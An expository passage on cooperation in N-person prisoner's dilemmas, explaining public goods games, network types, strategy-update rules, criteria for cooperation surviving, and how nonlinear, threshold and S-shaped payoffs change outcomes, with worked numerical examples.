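# Cooperation in N-person prisoner's dilemmas on networks: payoff shape, network structure and whether cooperation survives

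## The game, the network and what it means for cooperation to survive

In an N-person prisoner's dilemma, each member of a group earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. Economists, psychologists and biologists use the game to model pollution, overfishing and the upkeep of shared goods, where one person gives something up and many people share the benefit. Evolutionary game theorists study what happens to cooperators when players occasionally copy others who earn more. Cooperators die out when groups form at random in a large population, but they sometimes survive when each player meets only certain others on a network. Their survival there depends on how much each additional cooperator adds to the common benefit, who plays with whom, and how players change strategy.

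Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the older, two-person game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry uses four letters for its payoffs. Two cooperators receive R each (the reward) and two defectors receive P each (the punishment). When one defects and the other cooperates, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a higher payoff against a cooperator, because T > R, and against a defector, because P > S. Two players who each follow their own interest therefore receive P each, when they could have had R each by cooperating.

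### The dilemma in a group

In a larger group the payoff can depend on how many of the others cooperate, so two lists of numbers replace the four letters. Let n be the group size and j the number of cooperators among a player's n − 1 co-players. Write C(j) for what the player earns by cooperating and D(j) for what it earns by defecting. The game is an N-person prisoner's dilemma if

- D(j) > C(j) for every j from 0 to n − 1, and
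- C(n − 1) > D(0).

The *gain from switching*, C(j) − D(j), is what a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when j others cooperate. In a dilemma it is negative at every j. The *strict dilemma range* is the range of parameter values for which this holds.

Both conditions go back to the early 1970s. Henry Hamburger listed them, among others, in a 1973 paper on N-person prisoner's dilemmas, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes used them to define a social dilemma. Dawes (1974), in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*, matched both to Hamburger's list, and the first also to a condition set by the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, also required two more things: every player must be better off the more of the others cooperate, and there must be a smallest coalition, of size m greater than 1, whose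 members do better by cooperating than they would under universal defection, even if everybody outside it defects. If m equals n, an agreement to cooperate is worth signing only if everybody signs. If m is smaller, a partial coalition benefits its members, though it benefits the free riders outside it more. Schelling gives whaling as an example of a hopeless case, because if enough boats hunt without limit, the others gain nothing by holding back, however many of them there are.

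Schelling left open whether the group's total payoff is greatest when everybody cooperates, and it need not be. Dawes showed that a game can meet both conditions, with every player gaining from each additional cooperator among the others, and the total can still fall at some step as cooperators are added. This can happen because "all do better if all cooperate" compares only universal cooperation with universal defection.

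The standard example is the *public goods game*. Each cooperator pays a cost c into a pot, a factor r multiplies the pot, and all n members share the result equally, whether they paid or not. With the cost set to 1,

C(j) = r(j + 1)/n − 1 and D(j) = rj/n.

Take five players and r = 3. Each contribution of 1 becomes 3 in the pot and hands 0.6 to everybody, the contributor included.

| Cooperators among the other four (j) | Cooperator earns C(j) | Defector earns D(j) | Gain from switching |
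|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |

In every row, a player earns 0.4 less by cooperating than by defecting, but five cooperators earn 2 each while five defectors earn nothing. Schelling's smallest coalition, the smallest group of cooperators who earn more than they would if everyone defected, has two members. A lone contributor loses 0.4, while two contributors earn 0.2 each and the three free riders earn 1.2 each. Switching to cooperation changes a player's payoff by r/n − 1 at every j, so the linear public goods game is a dilemma exactly when r lies between 1 and n.

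Dawes (1973), in *The Commons Dilemma Game*, had described the same structure in terms of harm. A driver who doesn't buy an anti-pollution device saves the money, and everybody shares the dirty air. In the formal version, each defector gains an extra sum and the group pays a larger fine, which all members split. Setting the extra sum to 1 and the fine to 3 in a group of five gives the payoffs in the table. Dawes also pointed out that if the group grows while the sums stay fixed, each player feels less of the harm it does, so defection becomes more attractive. With r = 3, a contribution lowers the giver's payoff by 0.4 in a group of five, 0.7 in a group of ten and 0.97 in a group of a hundred.

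To find out whether a game is a dilemma, one has to compare what a player earns by defecting with what *the same player* would earn by cooperating. Dawes warned in 1974 against comparing a defector with a cooperator in the same group instead, because that defector has one more cooperator among its co-players. Suppose r = 6 in the group of five. Every contribution now returns 1.2 to the person who makes it, so a self-interested player would contribute, but any defector in the group still earns 1 more than any cooperator in it. Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, define a multiplayer dilemma by the comparison within the group, which alone would count this game as a dilemma, but they then keep r between 1 and n, where the two comparisons agree. The difference between the comparisons matters once players copy each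 other. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, argue that if the group is the whole population and higher earners reproduce more, defectors will probably take over at any r, including values above n, where no dilemma exists. Work on networks more often makes the opposite mistake of finding that cooperation wins at some large r without checking whether a player would still earn more by defecting.

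### When a group game is a sum of two-person games

Both payoff columns in the table rise in equal steps of 0.6, so the five-person game can be split into two-person games. Dawes credits Hamburger with the general proof that if C(j) and D(j) are straight lines in j, the group game is the same as one in which each player plays a two-person game with each of the n − 1 others at once. Chalub and Souza give the two-person payoffs for the public goods game, which are averaged over a player's opponents. A cooperator earns r − 1 against a cooperator and r/n − 1 against a defector. A defector earns r(n − 1)/n against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. For n = 5 and r = 3 these are R = 2, S = −0.4, T = 2.4 and P = 0, an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator who faces two cooperators and two defectors then averages (2 + 2 − 0.4 − 0.4)/4 = 0.8, the table's entry for j = 2.

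The game can't be written as a sum of two-person games when payoffs aren't linear in the number of cooperators. Suppose there are three players, r = 2.4, and each further contribution is worth half as much as the one before, so that the first gives everybody 0.8, the second 0.4 and the third 0.2. A cooperator earns −0.2, 0.2 or 0.4 when zero, one or two others cooperate, and a defector earns 0, 0.8 or 1.2. This is a proper dilemma, since a defector earns more in each case, yet three cooperators earn 0.4 each and three defectors earn 0. If the game were a sum of two-person games, a cooperator playing with one cooperator and one defector would earn 0.1, the midpoint of −0.2 and 0.4. It earns 0.2, so no two-person game reproduces these payoffs. The ratio between the worth of one contribution and the one before it, here one half, is the *shape factor* w, and w = 1 gives the linear game.

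On a network, a linear group game amounts to a two-person game between every pair of players who share a group, so the older theory of two-person games applies. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026) use this reduction in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* to check their method on a linear game, but they need new equations for nonlinear games.

### Five kinds of network

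A network consists of players and links, and k is the number of neighbours a player has. The baseline for every network is the *well-mixed population*, in which groups form at random and links play no part. *Clustering* measures how often two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other, forming a triangle.

In a **cycle**, people sit around a very large table and each deals only with their left and right neighbors, so k = 2.

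A **square lattice** is a chessboard with a player on every square. Each player's neighbours are the players on the four squares that share a side with their own. Modellers usually join the left edge to the right and the top to the bottom so that nobody sits at a border. No two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other, so clustering is zero.

In a **random regular** network everyone again has the same number of neighbours, but the links are random. For example, each of a hundred people might be linked to four others drawn at random. Triangles are rare in large networks of this kind.

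A **small-world** network lies between a regular lattice and a random network. Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, start with a ring of 100 players, each linked to the two nearest on either side, and move the far end of each link to a random player with probability p. When p is zero, about half of the pairs of a player's neighbours are linked to each other. This share, called clustering, falls roughly as (1 − p)³, to about 0.36 when a tenth of the links move and about 0.06 when half of them do. Moving a few links is enough to create shortcuts across the ring while keeping most of the triangles.

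In a **scale-free** network, the number of neighbours per player follows a power law, and a few players, called *hubs*, have very many. Such networks are usually built by adding players one at a time. In one of Wang and Su's versions, the network starts with two players and 98 more join. Each newcomer makes two links and is more likely to choose players who already have many. Players have about four neighbours on average, but early arrivals tend to collect far more, and late ones often keep only their original two.

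### Putting group games on a network

Network links join pairs of players, so a group game needs a rule for forming groups. The older rule is to let every player host a group of itself and all its neighbours. A player with k neighbours therefore plays in k + 1 games, its own and one hosted by each neighbour. The review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) describes this set-up for lattices. On the square lattice, each group has n = 5 members and each player belongs to g = 5 groups. On a honeycomb lattice, where players have three neighbours, both numbers are four.

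Hosting makes players interact beyond their neighbours. A player on the square lattice meets twelve others: the four next to it, the four diagonal to it and the four two steps away in a straight line. It shares two groups with each adjacent or diagonal player and one with each of the others. It can usually copy only the four adjacent players, so it cannot directly adopt the strategies of the other eight.

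Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, object to this for two reasons. First, an ordinary network has no unique rule for turning links into groups. Three people who are all linked may meet as a trio or as three separate pairs, and the network is the same in both cases. Second, members of a hosted group often have no link to each other, so they cannot copy one another. They instead use a *hypergraph*, a list of groups of any size, each of which plays one game. Group size n and number of groups g can then vary independently, whereas hosting on a regular network fixes both at k + 1.

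*Evolutionary game on any hypergraph* (2024) illustrates the idea with six players in three groups. Players 1, 2 and 3 form a trio, players 2, 3, 4 and 5 a quartet, and players 5 and 6 a pair. Player 2 belongs to both the trio and the quartet, so if it cooperates, it pays the cost in both. It then receives a third of r from each cooperator in the trio and a quarter of r from each cooperator in the quartet, including itself in both cases.

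When groups differ in size, the game can be a dilemma for some players and not for others. If r = 2.5 in this small hypergraph, player 6, who belongs only to the pair, gets back 1.25 for a contribution of 1, so it does better by cooperating and faces no dilemma. Player 5 also gains 0.25 by contributing in the pair but loses 0.375 in the quartet, and because it uses one strategy in both groups, it does better by defecting. For the linear game, the general test is to sum r/n − 1 over all the groups a player belongs to. The dilemma is strict for the whole network only if this sum is negative for every player. If all groups have the same size, this condition reduces to r < n. The same test applies to hosted groups on a network with hubs, where a player with a single neighbour hosts a game for two.

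### How players change strategy

An *update rule* fixes who copies whom. Four of them account for most of the literature.

- *Death-birth*: a random player vacates its place, and its neighbours compete to fill it with a copy of themselves. Those with higher payoffs have better chances.
- *Birth-death*: the whole population competes to reproduce, again with an advantage for higher payoffs, and the winner's copy replaces one of its neighbours at random. Chalub and Souza use the version without a network, the Moran process.
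- *Pairwise comparison*: a random player looks at one random neighbour and adopts its strategy with a probability that rises with the neighbour's lead in payoff.
- *Copy the best*: a player looks at itself and all its neighbours and takes the strategy of whoever earned most. The textbook chapter *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules* has a simple program for it, in which chance enters only to break ties.

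The rules differ in which players' payoffs are compared, and that is enough to change the result. On a long cycle where every player hosts a group of three, with r = 2 and cost 1, each player would earn more by defecting because r is below 3. Where a long row of cooperators meets a long row of defectors, the last cooperator earns 1 in total over its three games and the cooperator behind it earns 2.33, while the first defector earns 2 and the defector behind it earns 0.67.

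Under pairwise comparison, the last cooperator, with a payoff of 1, competes with the first defector, with a payoff of 2, so defection tends to advance. It also tends to advance under birth-death, because the border moves only when one of these two players reproduces across it. Under death-birth, the two never compete. If the first defector dies, the last cooperator, with 1, competes for the empty place with the second defector, with 0.67. If the last cooperator dies, the cooperator behind it, with 2.33, competes with the first defector, with 2. Cooperators have the higher payoff in both cases, so cooperation tends to advance. Under copy-the-best, the border doesn't move, because neither neighbour of the first defector has a higher payoff than it does, and the last cooperator copies the cooperator behind it. The same payoff table on the same network therefore gives three different outcomes,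 so the claim that "networks promote cooperation" means little without a stated update rule.

Cooperators at this border benefit from *assortment*, meeting other cooperators more often than they would under random mixing. Copying from neighbours is enough to create it, because copies sit next to their originals.

Models also differ in how strongly payoffs affect imitation. In Wang and Su's model, a player copies a neighbour whose payoff is higher by x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−sx)), where s is the strength of selection. If x = 1, the probability is 73 per cent at s = 1 and 50.25 per cent at s = 0.01. Most exact theory concerns *weak selection*, the limit of very small s, in which payoffs only slightly bias who copies whom. This limit makes the equations solvable, and it describes populations in which whom people imitate depends heavily on things other than this game.

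### Four meanings of "cooperation survives"

Simulation studies mostly report the *share of cooperators*. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, start with 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, run the game for 10,000 rounds and record the fraction who still cooperate. They take the lowest r at which this fraction is above zero as the point where cooperation emerges. The share need not last, because in a finite population without mutation, copying eventually leaves only cooperators or only defectors. A "stable" mixture is one that lasts longer than researchers run the simulation.

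Theorists more often begin with a single cooperator among defectors. As Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues note in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, the lone cooperator earns less than everybody else, so selection opposes it. Its strategy may still take over the whole population by chance, and the probability that this happens is called its *fixation probability*. If payoffs had no influence, each of the Z players would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population, so the fixation probability would be 1/Z. Theorists say that selection favours cooperation when a cooperator at a random position has a fixation probability above 1/Z. In a population of 100, a cooperator with a 1.1 per cent chance of taking over meets this standard, even though such cooperators die out 98.9 per cent of the time.

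A third criterion compares the fixation probability of one cooperator among defectors with that of one defector among cooperators. If the cooperator's probability is higher and mutants of both kinds appear rarely and equally often, the population spends more than half its time in the cooperative state.

The fourth is whether a population of cooperators can resist a defector. Molina and Earn (2021) explain that in a finite population this requires selection to oppose both the defector's initial spread and its eventual takeover.

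For linear games under death-birth and weak selection, Sheng and colleagues show that the 1/Z criterion and the comparison with defectors always agree. For nonlinear games they come apart, and the reason is visible in the case of three-person groups when each player belongs to very many of them, which is close to random mixing. There a lone cooperator beats 1/Z if

3 × (gain at j = 0) + 2 × (gain at j = 1) + (gain at j = 2) > 0,

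where the gains are gains from switching. The early ones weigh most because a new cooperator's descendants must first get through the period when cooperators are rare, and most lines end there. In the comparison with defectors, which *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* also works out, the three gains count equally: the defector has a difficult start of its own, at the other end of the scale, and the two biases cancel.

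Two games show how far the verdicts can differ. In the first, each contribution is worth 1.5 times the previous one and r = 2, so the gains from switching are −0.33, 0 and 0.5. In the second, each contribution is worth half the previous one and r = 4.5, so the gains are 0.5, −0.25 and −0.63.

| Criterion, with nearly random groups of three | w = 1.5, r = 2 | w = 0.5, r = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting share of cooperators | All if they start above about 45 per cent, none if below | A mixture with about 37 per cent |
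| Fixation probability above 1/Z | No | Yes |
| Cooperators take over more readily than defectors | Yes | No |
| Defectors cannot invade full cooperation | Yes | No |

In the first game, cooperators do well once they are common, so full cooperation is stable but hard to reach. In the second, they do well only while they are rare, so they invade easily but never take over the whole population. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* calls the first pattern bi-stability, where a lone mutant of either type has a fixation probability below 1/Z, and the second instability, where that probability is above 1/Z for both types. In *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues find three possible selection scenarios for two strategies in an infinite population and eight in a finite one, and the same payoffs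 can move from one scenario to another as the population grows.

Neither game in the table is a strict dilemma, since each has a value of j at which cooperating earns more than defecting. With random groups in a large population, a strict dilemma fails all four criteria because every gain from switching is negative, and so is any weighted average of those gains. A network can change that, as the border on the cycle suggests, but there too the starting point matters. The border in that example already had a long row of cooperators behind it. A lone cooperator on the same cycle earns −1, and when the place next to it falls vacant, it competes with a defector who earns 0.67. The odds are against it at first and turn in its favour only once its row has grown, so a simulation that starts with half cooperators and half defectors can end in full cooperation under rules that give a single mutant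 very little chance of spreading.

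## How the shape of the payoff function changes the game

Cooperators die out in every strict dilemma when groups form at random, so they can persist in a well-mixed population only if switching to cooperation raises a player's payoff at some value of j. In the linear public goods game, the gain from switching is the same at every j, so it is either always positive or never positive. When each further contribution is worth more or less than the one before, the gain varies with j and can change sign.

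### One number for the shape

Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, gave a simple model of how each additional cooperator can add less or more than the last, with examples from cell biology. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme that breaks down food outside the cell, where their neighbours can eat it too. The first producer in a group may keep every cell alive, but food from later producers is worth less and less as the cells fill up. With other enzymes, the reaction rate rises faster than the enzyme concentration, so each further producer adds more than the last.

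In units of the cost, the first contribution creates a total benefit of r, so each of the n members gets r/n. The second adds w·r/n for everybody, the third w²·r/n, and so on. A player who joins j other cooperators makes contribution number j + 1, so its gain from switching is

r·w^j/n − 1.

Now suppose a share x of a large population cooperates and groups form at random. Each co-player cooperates with probability x. If it does, it multiplies the value of the next contribution by w, and if it doesn't, it leaves that value alone. On average it multiplies the value by 1 − x + wx, which is 1 + (w − 1)x. The n − 1 co-players are independent draws, so their average factors multiply, and the average gain from switching is

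(r/n)(1 + (w − 1)x)^(n−1) − 1.

The *replicator equation*, the usual equation for copying in a very large population, sets the rate of change of x to x(1 − x) times this average gain. Cooperators therefore spread when the gain is positive and decline when it is negative.

When cooperators are rare, x is close to 0 and the average gain is r/n − 1. They can invade if r > n. The shape factor has no influence here, because a lone cooperator always makes the first contribution. When nearly everybody cooperates, x is close to 1 and the average gain is r·w^(n−1)/n − 1, so full cooperation resists defectors if r > n/w^(n−1). Between these two ends the average gain only rises with x (if w is above 1) or only falls (if w is below 1). It can cross zero at most once, at

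x* = ((n/r)^(1/(n−1)) − 1)/(w − 1).

The two thresholds leave four possible outcomes.

| | r below n | r above n |
|---|---|---|
| r below n/w^(n−1) | Defection wins from any start | The population settles at the mixture x* (needs w < 1) |
| r above n/w^(n−1) | Cooperation wins if its share starts above x*, defection if below (needs w > 1) | Cooperation wins from any start |

Three games with five players show how this works.

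| Cooperators among the other four (j) | Gain, w = 1 and r = 3 | Gain, w = 1.25 and r = 3 | Gain, w = 0.8 and r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.40 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| 4 | −0.40 | 0.46 | −0.34 |
| Outcome | Defection wins | Cooperation spreads from a share above about 0.54 | The share of cooperators settles near 0.55 |

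Cooperators survive in the two curved games, but neither game is a prisoner's dilemma, because the values of r in the table are too high. With w = 1.25, five players face a strict dilemma only if r is between 0.61 and 2.05, and the table uses r = 3. Below 0.61, five cooperators would earn less than five defectors, and above 2.05, a player surrounded by cooperators does better by cooperating. With w = 0.8, the range is 1.49 to 5, and the table uses r = 8.

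Inside the strict dilemma range, the shape only changes how much a cooperator loses. With r = 2, cooperating among four defectors lowers a player's payoff by 0.6 at all three values of w. Among four cooperators, it lowers the payoff by 0.02 with w = 1.25, 0.6 in the linear game and 0.84 with w = 0.8. Cooperators die out in random groups in all three cases, though a player who mostly meets other cooperators would lose far less under synergy.

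### Snowdrift games and stag hunts

The two curved games in the table are group versions of two-person games. In the *snowdrift game*, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would rather leave the shovelling to the other, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck, so T > R > S > P. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by doing what the other does, and R > T > P > S. With more players, someone in a snowdrift game does better by cooperating when few others cooperate, but by defecting when many do. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice only once enough others cooperate.

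In both the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, a population can end up earning less than it would if everybody cooperated. Hauert (2005), in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, an interactive companion to the model, points this out for the snowdrift mixture. With w = 0.8 and r = 8, everybody earns 3 on average at the mixture, and would earn 4.38 if all cooperated. In the stag hunt with w = 1.25 and r = 3, everybody earns 3.92 under full cooperation, and no defector can invade. But a population of defectors, who earn nothing, can't reach full cooperation through single mutants, because a lone cooperator loses 0.4.

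Hauert also says that even when cooperation wins from any starting point, the game remains a social dilemma in one sense, because a defector in a mixed group earns more than the cooperators beside it. Dawes warned against this comparison, and *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) also uses it to explain why defection is dominant in the linear game.

Changing only the group size can move a game through several of these outcomes. With w = 0.8 and r = 8, everybody ends up cooperating in groups of four. The share of cooperators settles at 55 per cent in groups of five, 28 per cent in groups of six and 11 per cent in groups of seven. In groups of eight or more, cooperators disappear.

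Hauert and colleagues conclude that larger groups generally favour defection, but synergy can reverse this effect. With w = 1.25 and r = 3, the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread is 54 per cent in groups of five, 57 per cent in groups of ten and only 24 per cent in groups of fifty. They state that, when w is above 1 and r is below n, defectors take over once the group exceeds a critical size, but their own condition for two stable states implies the reverse. The formula is hard to believe for a group of fifty, where the last contribution would be worth about 56,000 times the first. Real benefits have to level off somewhere, so a model of larger groups needs a payoff curve that a single shape factor can't produce.

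### Reading the outcome from the signs

For an arbitrary payoff function, the average gain is a polynomial in x of degree n − 1, and no general formula solves polynomials of degree above four. Researchers used to treat each such game separately, with long algebra or numerical work. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, showed that for most games in the literature it is enough to write down the gains from switching in order, from j = 0 to j = n − 1, and look at their signs. Leaving out any zeros:

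- Full defection is stable exactly when the first sign is minus, and full cooperation exactly when the last sign is plus.
- The number of mixed equilibria equals the number of sign changes in the list, or is smaller by an even number. (An equilibrium where the average gain touches zero without crossing counts twice.)
- A mixed equilibrium is stable if the average gain goes from positive to negative as x rises through it.

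Intuitively, as cooperators become more common, the weight in the average moves steadily from the start of the list to its end, so the average can't change sign more often than the list does.

A list of gains without a sign change therefore has no mixed equilibrium, and this is the case in every strict dilemma. A list with one sign change has exactly one mixed equilibrium, which is stable if the change is from plus to minus, as in the snowdrift game, and a tipping point if it is from minus to plus, as in the stag hunt. A list with two sign changes may have two mixed equilibria or none, depending on the sizes of the gains.

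The rule also works when the gains vary for a reason other than the curve of the benefit. Hauert and colleagues consider groups of three in which defectors compete, so that each one halves what every other defector gets. With a linear benefit and r = 2.73, all three gains would be −0.09 without this competition, and the game would be a strict dilemma. The competition raises the middle gain to 0.36, so cooperators die out if they start below 11 per cent and settle at 89 per cent if they start above 11 per cent.

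### Thresholds

Some goods exist only if enough people contribute. Suppose every member of the group receives a benefit v, in units of the cost of cooperating, once m members cooperate, and further contributions add nothing. A player's contribution then affects the benefit only if exactly m − 1 others cooperate. Switching from defection to cooperation changes the player's payoff by v − 1 in that case and by −1 otherwise.

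The average gain is v times the probability that exactly m − 1 of the others cooperate, minus 1. The results below are for five players and v = 4.

| Cooperators needed (m) | Share below which cooperators die out | Share at which the population settles if it starts above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1 |

If one volunteer is enough to produce the group benefit, the game is a snowdrift game, and if everyone must contribute, it is a stag hunt. At thresholds in between, cooperating yields a lower payoff than defecting when cooperators are rare, a higher payoff when they are moderately common, and a lower one again when they are very common. A higher threshold makes cooperation harder to start, but once established, cooperation settles at a higher level.

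This kind of game is never an N-person prisoner's dilemma, because five cooperators earn less than five defectors if v is below 1, and the player who completes the quota gains by contributing if v is above 1. But a v above 1 isn't enough to sustain cooperation. With m = 3, the chance that exactly two of the four others cooperate never exceeds 3/8, so v has to be above 2.67 before cooperators can persist at any share. When v is between 1 and 2.67, a player would sometimes do better by cooperating, but not often enough to make up for the wasted contributions.

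Any one contribution is less likely to be decisive in a larger group. If a group needs 51 cooperators out of 101, v must exceed about 12.6, and if it needs 501 out of 1,001, about 40. Because v is the return to each member, the total value of a good that the group must divide, like meat, would have to grow faster than the group.

The risk of a wasted contribution also creates the tipping point. Peña and colleagues discuss games from economics in which cooperators pay only if the group reaches its threshold, as with a money-back guarantee. The gains for five players with m = 3 and v = 4 then become 0, 0, 3, −1 and −1. The first nonzero gain is now positive, so defection is unstable, and the population settles at 73 per cent cooperation from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors. Without the refund it settles at nearly the same level, 71 per cent, but only if it starts above 29 per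 cent.

### S-shaped benefits

Many collective tasks need a minimum number of contributors, and any beyond that minimum still add something. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) models a group that produces nothing below a threshold and more with each contributor above it. In this model, a large population can end in defection, pure coordination or coexistence, depending on the parameters, and several equilibria can exist at once.

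A threshold can sustain cooperation even though it only takes payoffs away. In the linear game with five players and r = 4, defection wins. If the group instead loses the whole benefit unless at least three members contribute, groups with three or more cooperators earn exactly what they did before, yet a population that starts with more than 41 per cent cooperators now settles at 82 per cent. This happens because the third contributor also secures the value of the first two contributions, and so gains 2.4 at a cost of 1. The strict dilemma now covers only r between 1 and 1.67, rather than between 1 and 5. Defection still wins from 1.67 to 3.31, and cooperators can persist between 3.31 and 5.

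Pacheco and colleagues also found that selection can change direction when the population is about as small as the group. This happens because a player is never its own co-player, so in a small population a cooperator meets noticeably fewer cooperators than a defector does. In the linear game with random groups, this moves the threshold from r = n to r = n(Z − 1)/(Z − n). For groups of five, the threshold is 5.2 in a population of 100 and 9 in a population of ten. The formulas for large populations therefore overstate how well cooperation does in small ones.

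A smooth S-shaped benefit, which first accelerates and then levels off, gives a similar result. With a constant cost, the gain from switching rises with j and then falls, so it changes sign at most twice. Peña and colleagues show that if the gain is negative at both ends but its average is positive for some intermediate share of cooperators, there is a tipping point and, above it, a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. If the average is never positive, defection takes over.

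*Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* (Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm, 2022) illustrates the threshold case with a hunt in which eight people share the meat. In one version the hunt needs five hunters. If it succeeds, each hunter gets 2 and each idler 3; if too few take part, each hunter loses 1. Cooperators can't persist in random groups, because the chance of being the decisive fifth hunter never exceeds 29 per cent and would have to exceed a third. In another version four hunters are enough and each hunter loses only 0.5 if the hunt fails. Cooperators then persist at about 47 per cent of the population if they start above 30 per cent.

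A lone hunter always loses, so cooperators needed some other way to reach 30 per cent. Kristensen and colleagues propose that early humans mostly hunted with relatives, so cooperators met cooperators and could spread from rarity. Later, when people grouped with strangers, the nonlinear benefit kept cooperation going. In their model both parts are necessary, since a linear game would have lost cooperation once the families mixed. But the result depends on the payoffs. In the version that takes five hunters, cooperation collapses when grouping with kin falls too low, and a small increase in kin grouping doesn't bring it back.

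These games give players only two options, but *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games* (Deng and Chu, 2011) lets them choose how much to give. In the linear game, giving nothing was the stable strategy. With a sharp threshold, giving exactly the threshold amount was stable but fragile, since players who gave nothing could invade. An S-shaped benefit could make contributions of more than half robust against invasion, so a gradual slope may protect cooperation better than a step.

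### Groups of different sizes

People usually belong to small groups and larger ones at the same time, and the benefit need not have the same shape in both. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) modelled a mixture of games of two sizes, each with its own shape factor. If both sizes show discounting, or both show synergy, the mixture behaves like a single game with shifted thresholds. If one shows discounting and the other synergy, there can be two mixed equilibria. They proved that there are never more than two, and simulations with 12,000 players matched their equations.

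Suppose that r = 2.2 and that four games in five are between two players, with each further contribution worth half the one before, while the rest are between three players, with each worth twice the one before. The pair game is then a snowdrift game, where the gain from cooperating is 0.1 if the other player defects and −0.45 if they cooperate. The trio game is a stag hunt, where the gain is −0.27, 0.47 or 1.93 with zero, one or two other cooperators. When cooperators are rare, their gains in pairs outweigh their losses in trios, and when they are common the reverse is true. In between, cooperating brings a net loss. The population therefore has two stable states, at 24 and 100 per cent cooperators, with a tipping point at 76 per cent.

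The sign-change rule also covers this case. The pair game's two gains are equivalent to a list of three with their average in the middle. Weighted four to one, the two games therefore combine into the single list 0.027, −0.047, 0.027. The signs change twice, and the first and last entries are positive.

In this example, the population's history then matters a great deal, but only when r is between 2.14 and 2.22. As r rises through this range, the share of cooperators in the stable mixture grows from zero to one half. At 2.22 the mixture vanishes and the population jumps to full cooperation. If r then falls, everybody keeps cooperating until 2.14, where cooperation collapses entirely. Llabrés and colleagues find that the region with both states shrinks as three-player games become more common. They also ran the game on scale-free hypergraphs, where hubs shift these transitions.

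### Are real public goods nonlinear?

Archetti and Scheuring's review, *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, argues that public goods in organisms from bacteria to humans are usually nonlinear functions of the contributions, which makes cooperation possible without assortment. Archetti, Scheuring and Yu (2020), in *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons*, challenge the common view that only assortment or enforcement can solve the problem of free-riding.

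The first half of the claim, that benefits are curved, is easy to accept. If benefits were linear, each contribution would add the same amount. But cells gain less from extra food as they fill up, and a hunting party can be too small to catch anything. Kristensen and colleagues cite field evidence that returns from hunting are roughly S-shaped in the number of hunters.

Curvature can also come from how long groups last. *Evolving synergetic interactions* (Wu, Arranz and colleagues, 2016) models groups of three in which players play only two-person games, and groups break up at rates that depend on how many cooperators they contain. The average payoffs are the same as in a three-person game in which each payoff is multiplied by the group's lifetime. If groups with more cooperators last longer, the result looks like synergy, but it is equally a case of assortment, because cooperators then spend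 more of their time together. A curve fitted to average payoffs in the field might therefore partly reflect who stays with whom.

A curved payoff function is not enough to establish the second half of the claim. The gain from switching must also become positive somewhere, and by enough to outweigh the places where it is negative. Few studies have measured this. The best example in Hauert and colleagues' discussion is yeast. Duncan Greig and Michael Travisano found in 2004 that cheating was advantageous only when a substantial fraction of the cells were producing the enzyme, as a snowdrift game predicts. For sticklebacks, small fish that approach predators in pairs to inspect them, experimenters had established only that T > R > S. Whether the fish face a prisoner's dilemma or a snowdrift game also depends on where P lies, which was unknown. In viruses that infect bacteria, Paul Turner and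 Lin Chao measured a prisoner's dilemma between two strains in 1999, and in 2003 reported that selection had turned the payoffs into those of a snowdrift game.

People's behaviour is weaker evidence. Kristensen and colleagues note that participants in linear laboratory games often match what others give, and that chat logs show many of them mistaking the game for a coordination problem. They infer that people learned these habits in nonlinear games outside the laboratory. But the behaviour reflects what people expect from a shared task, and they could have formed those expectations through repeated dealings with the same partners just as well as from the shape of the benefit.

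The claim is most convincing for small groups whose members get a large part of what they produce, such as a few cells around a source of food. It is much less convincing for Dawes's driver, who shares the air with a whole city. The harm from exhaust fumes may well be a curved function of the number of dirty cars. But one car hardly changes the air anyone breathes, so the driver's own share of the improvement is far below the price of the device, however many cars are dirty. The game is therefore a strict dilemma despite the curve.

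## Why cooperators can hold out when everyone has the same number of neighbours

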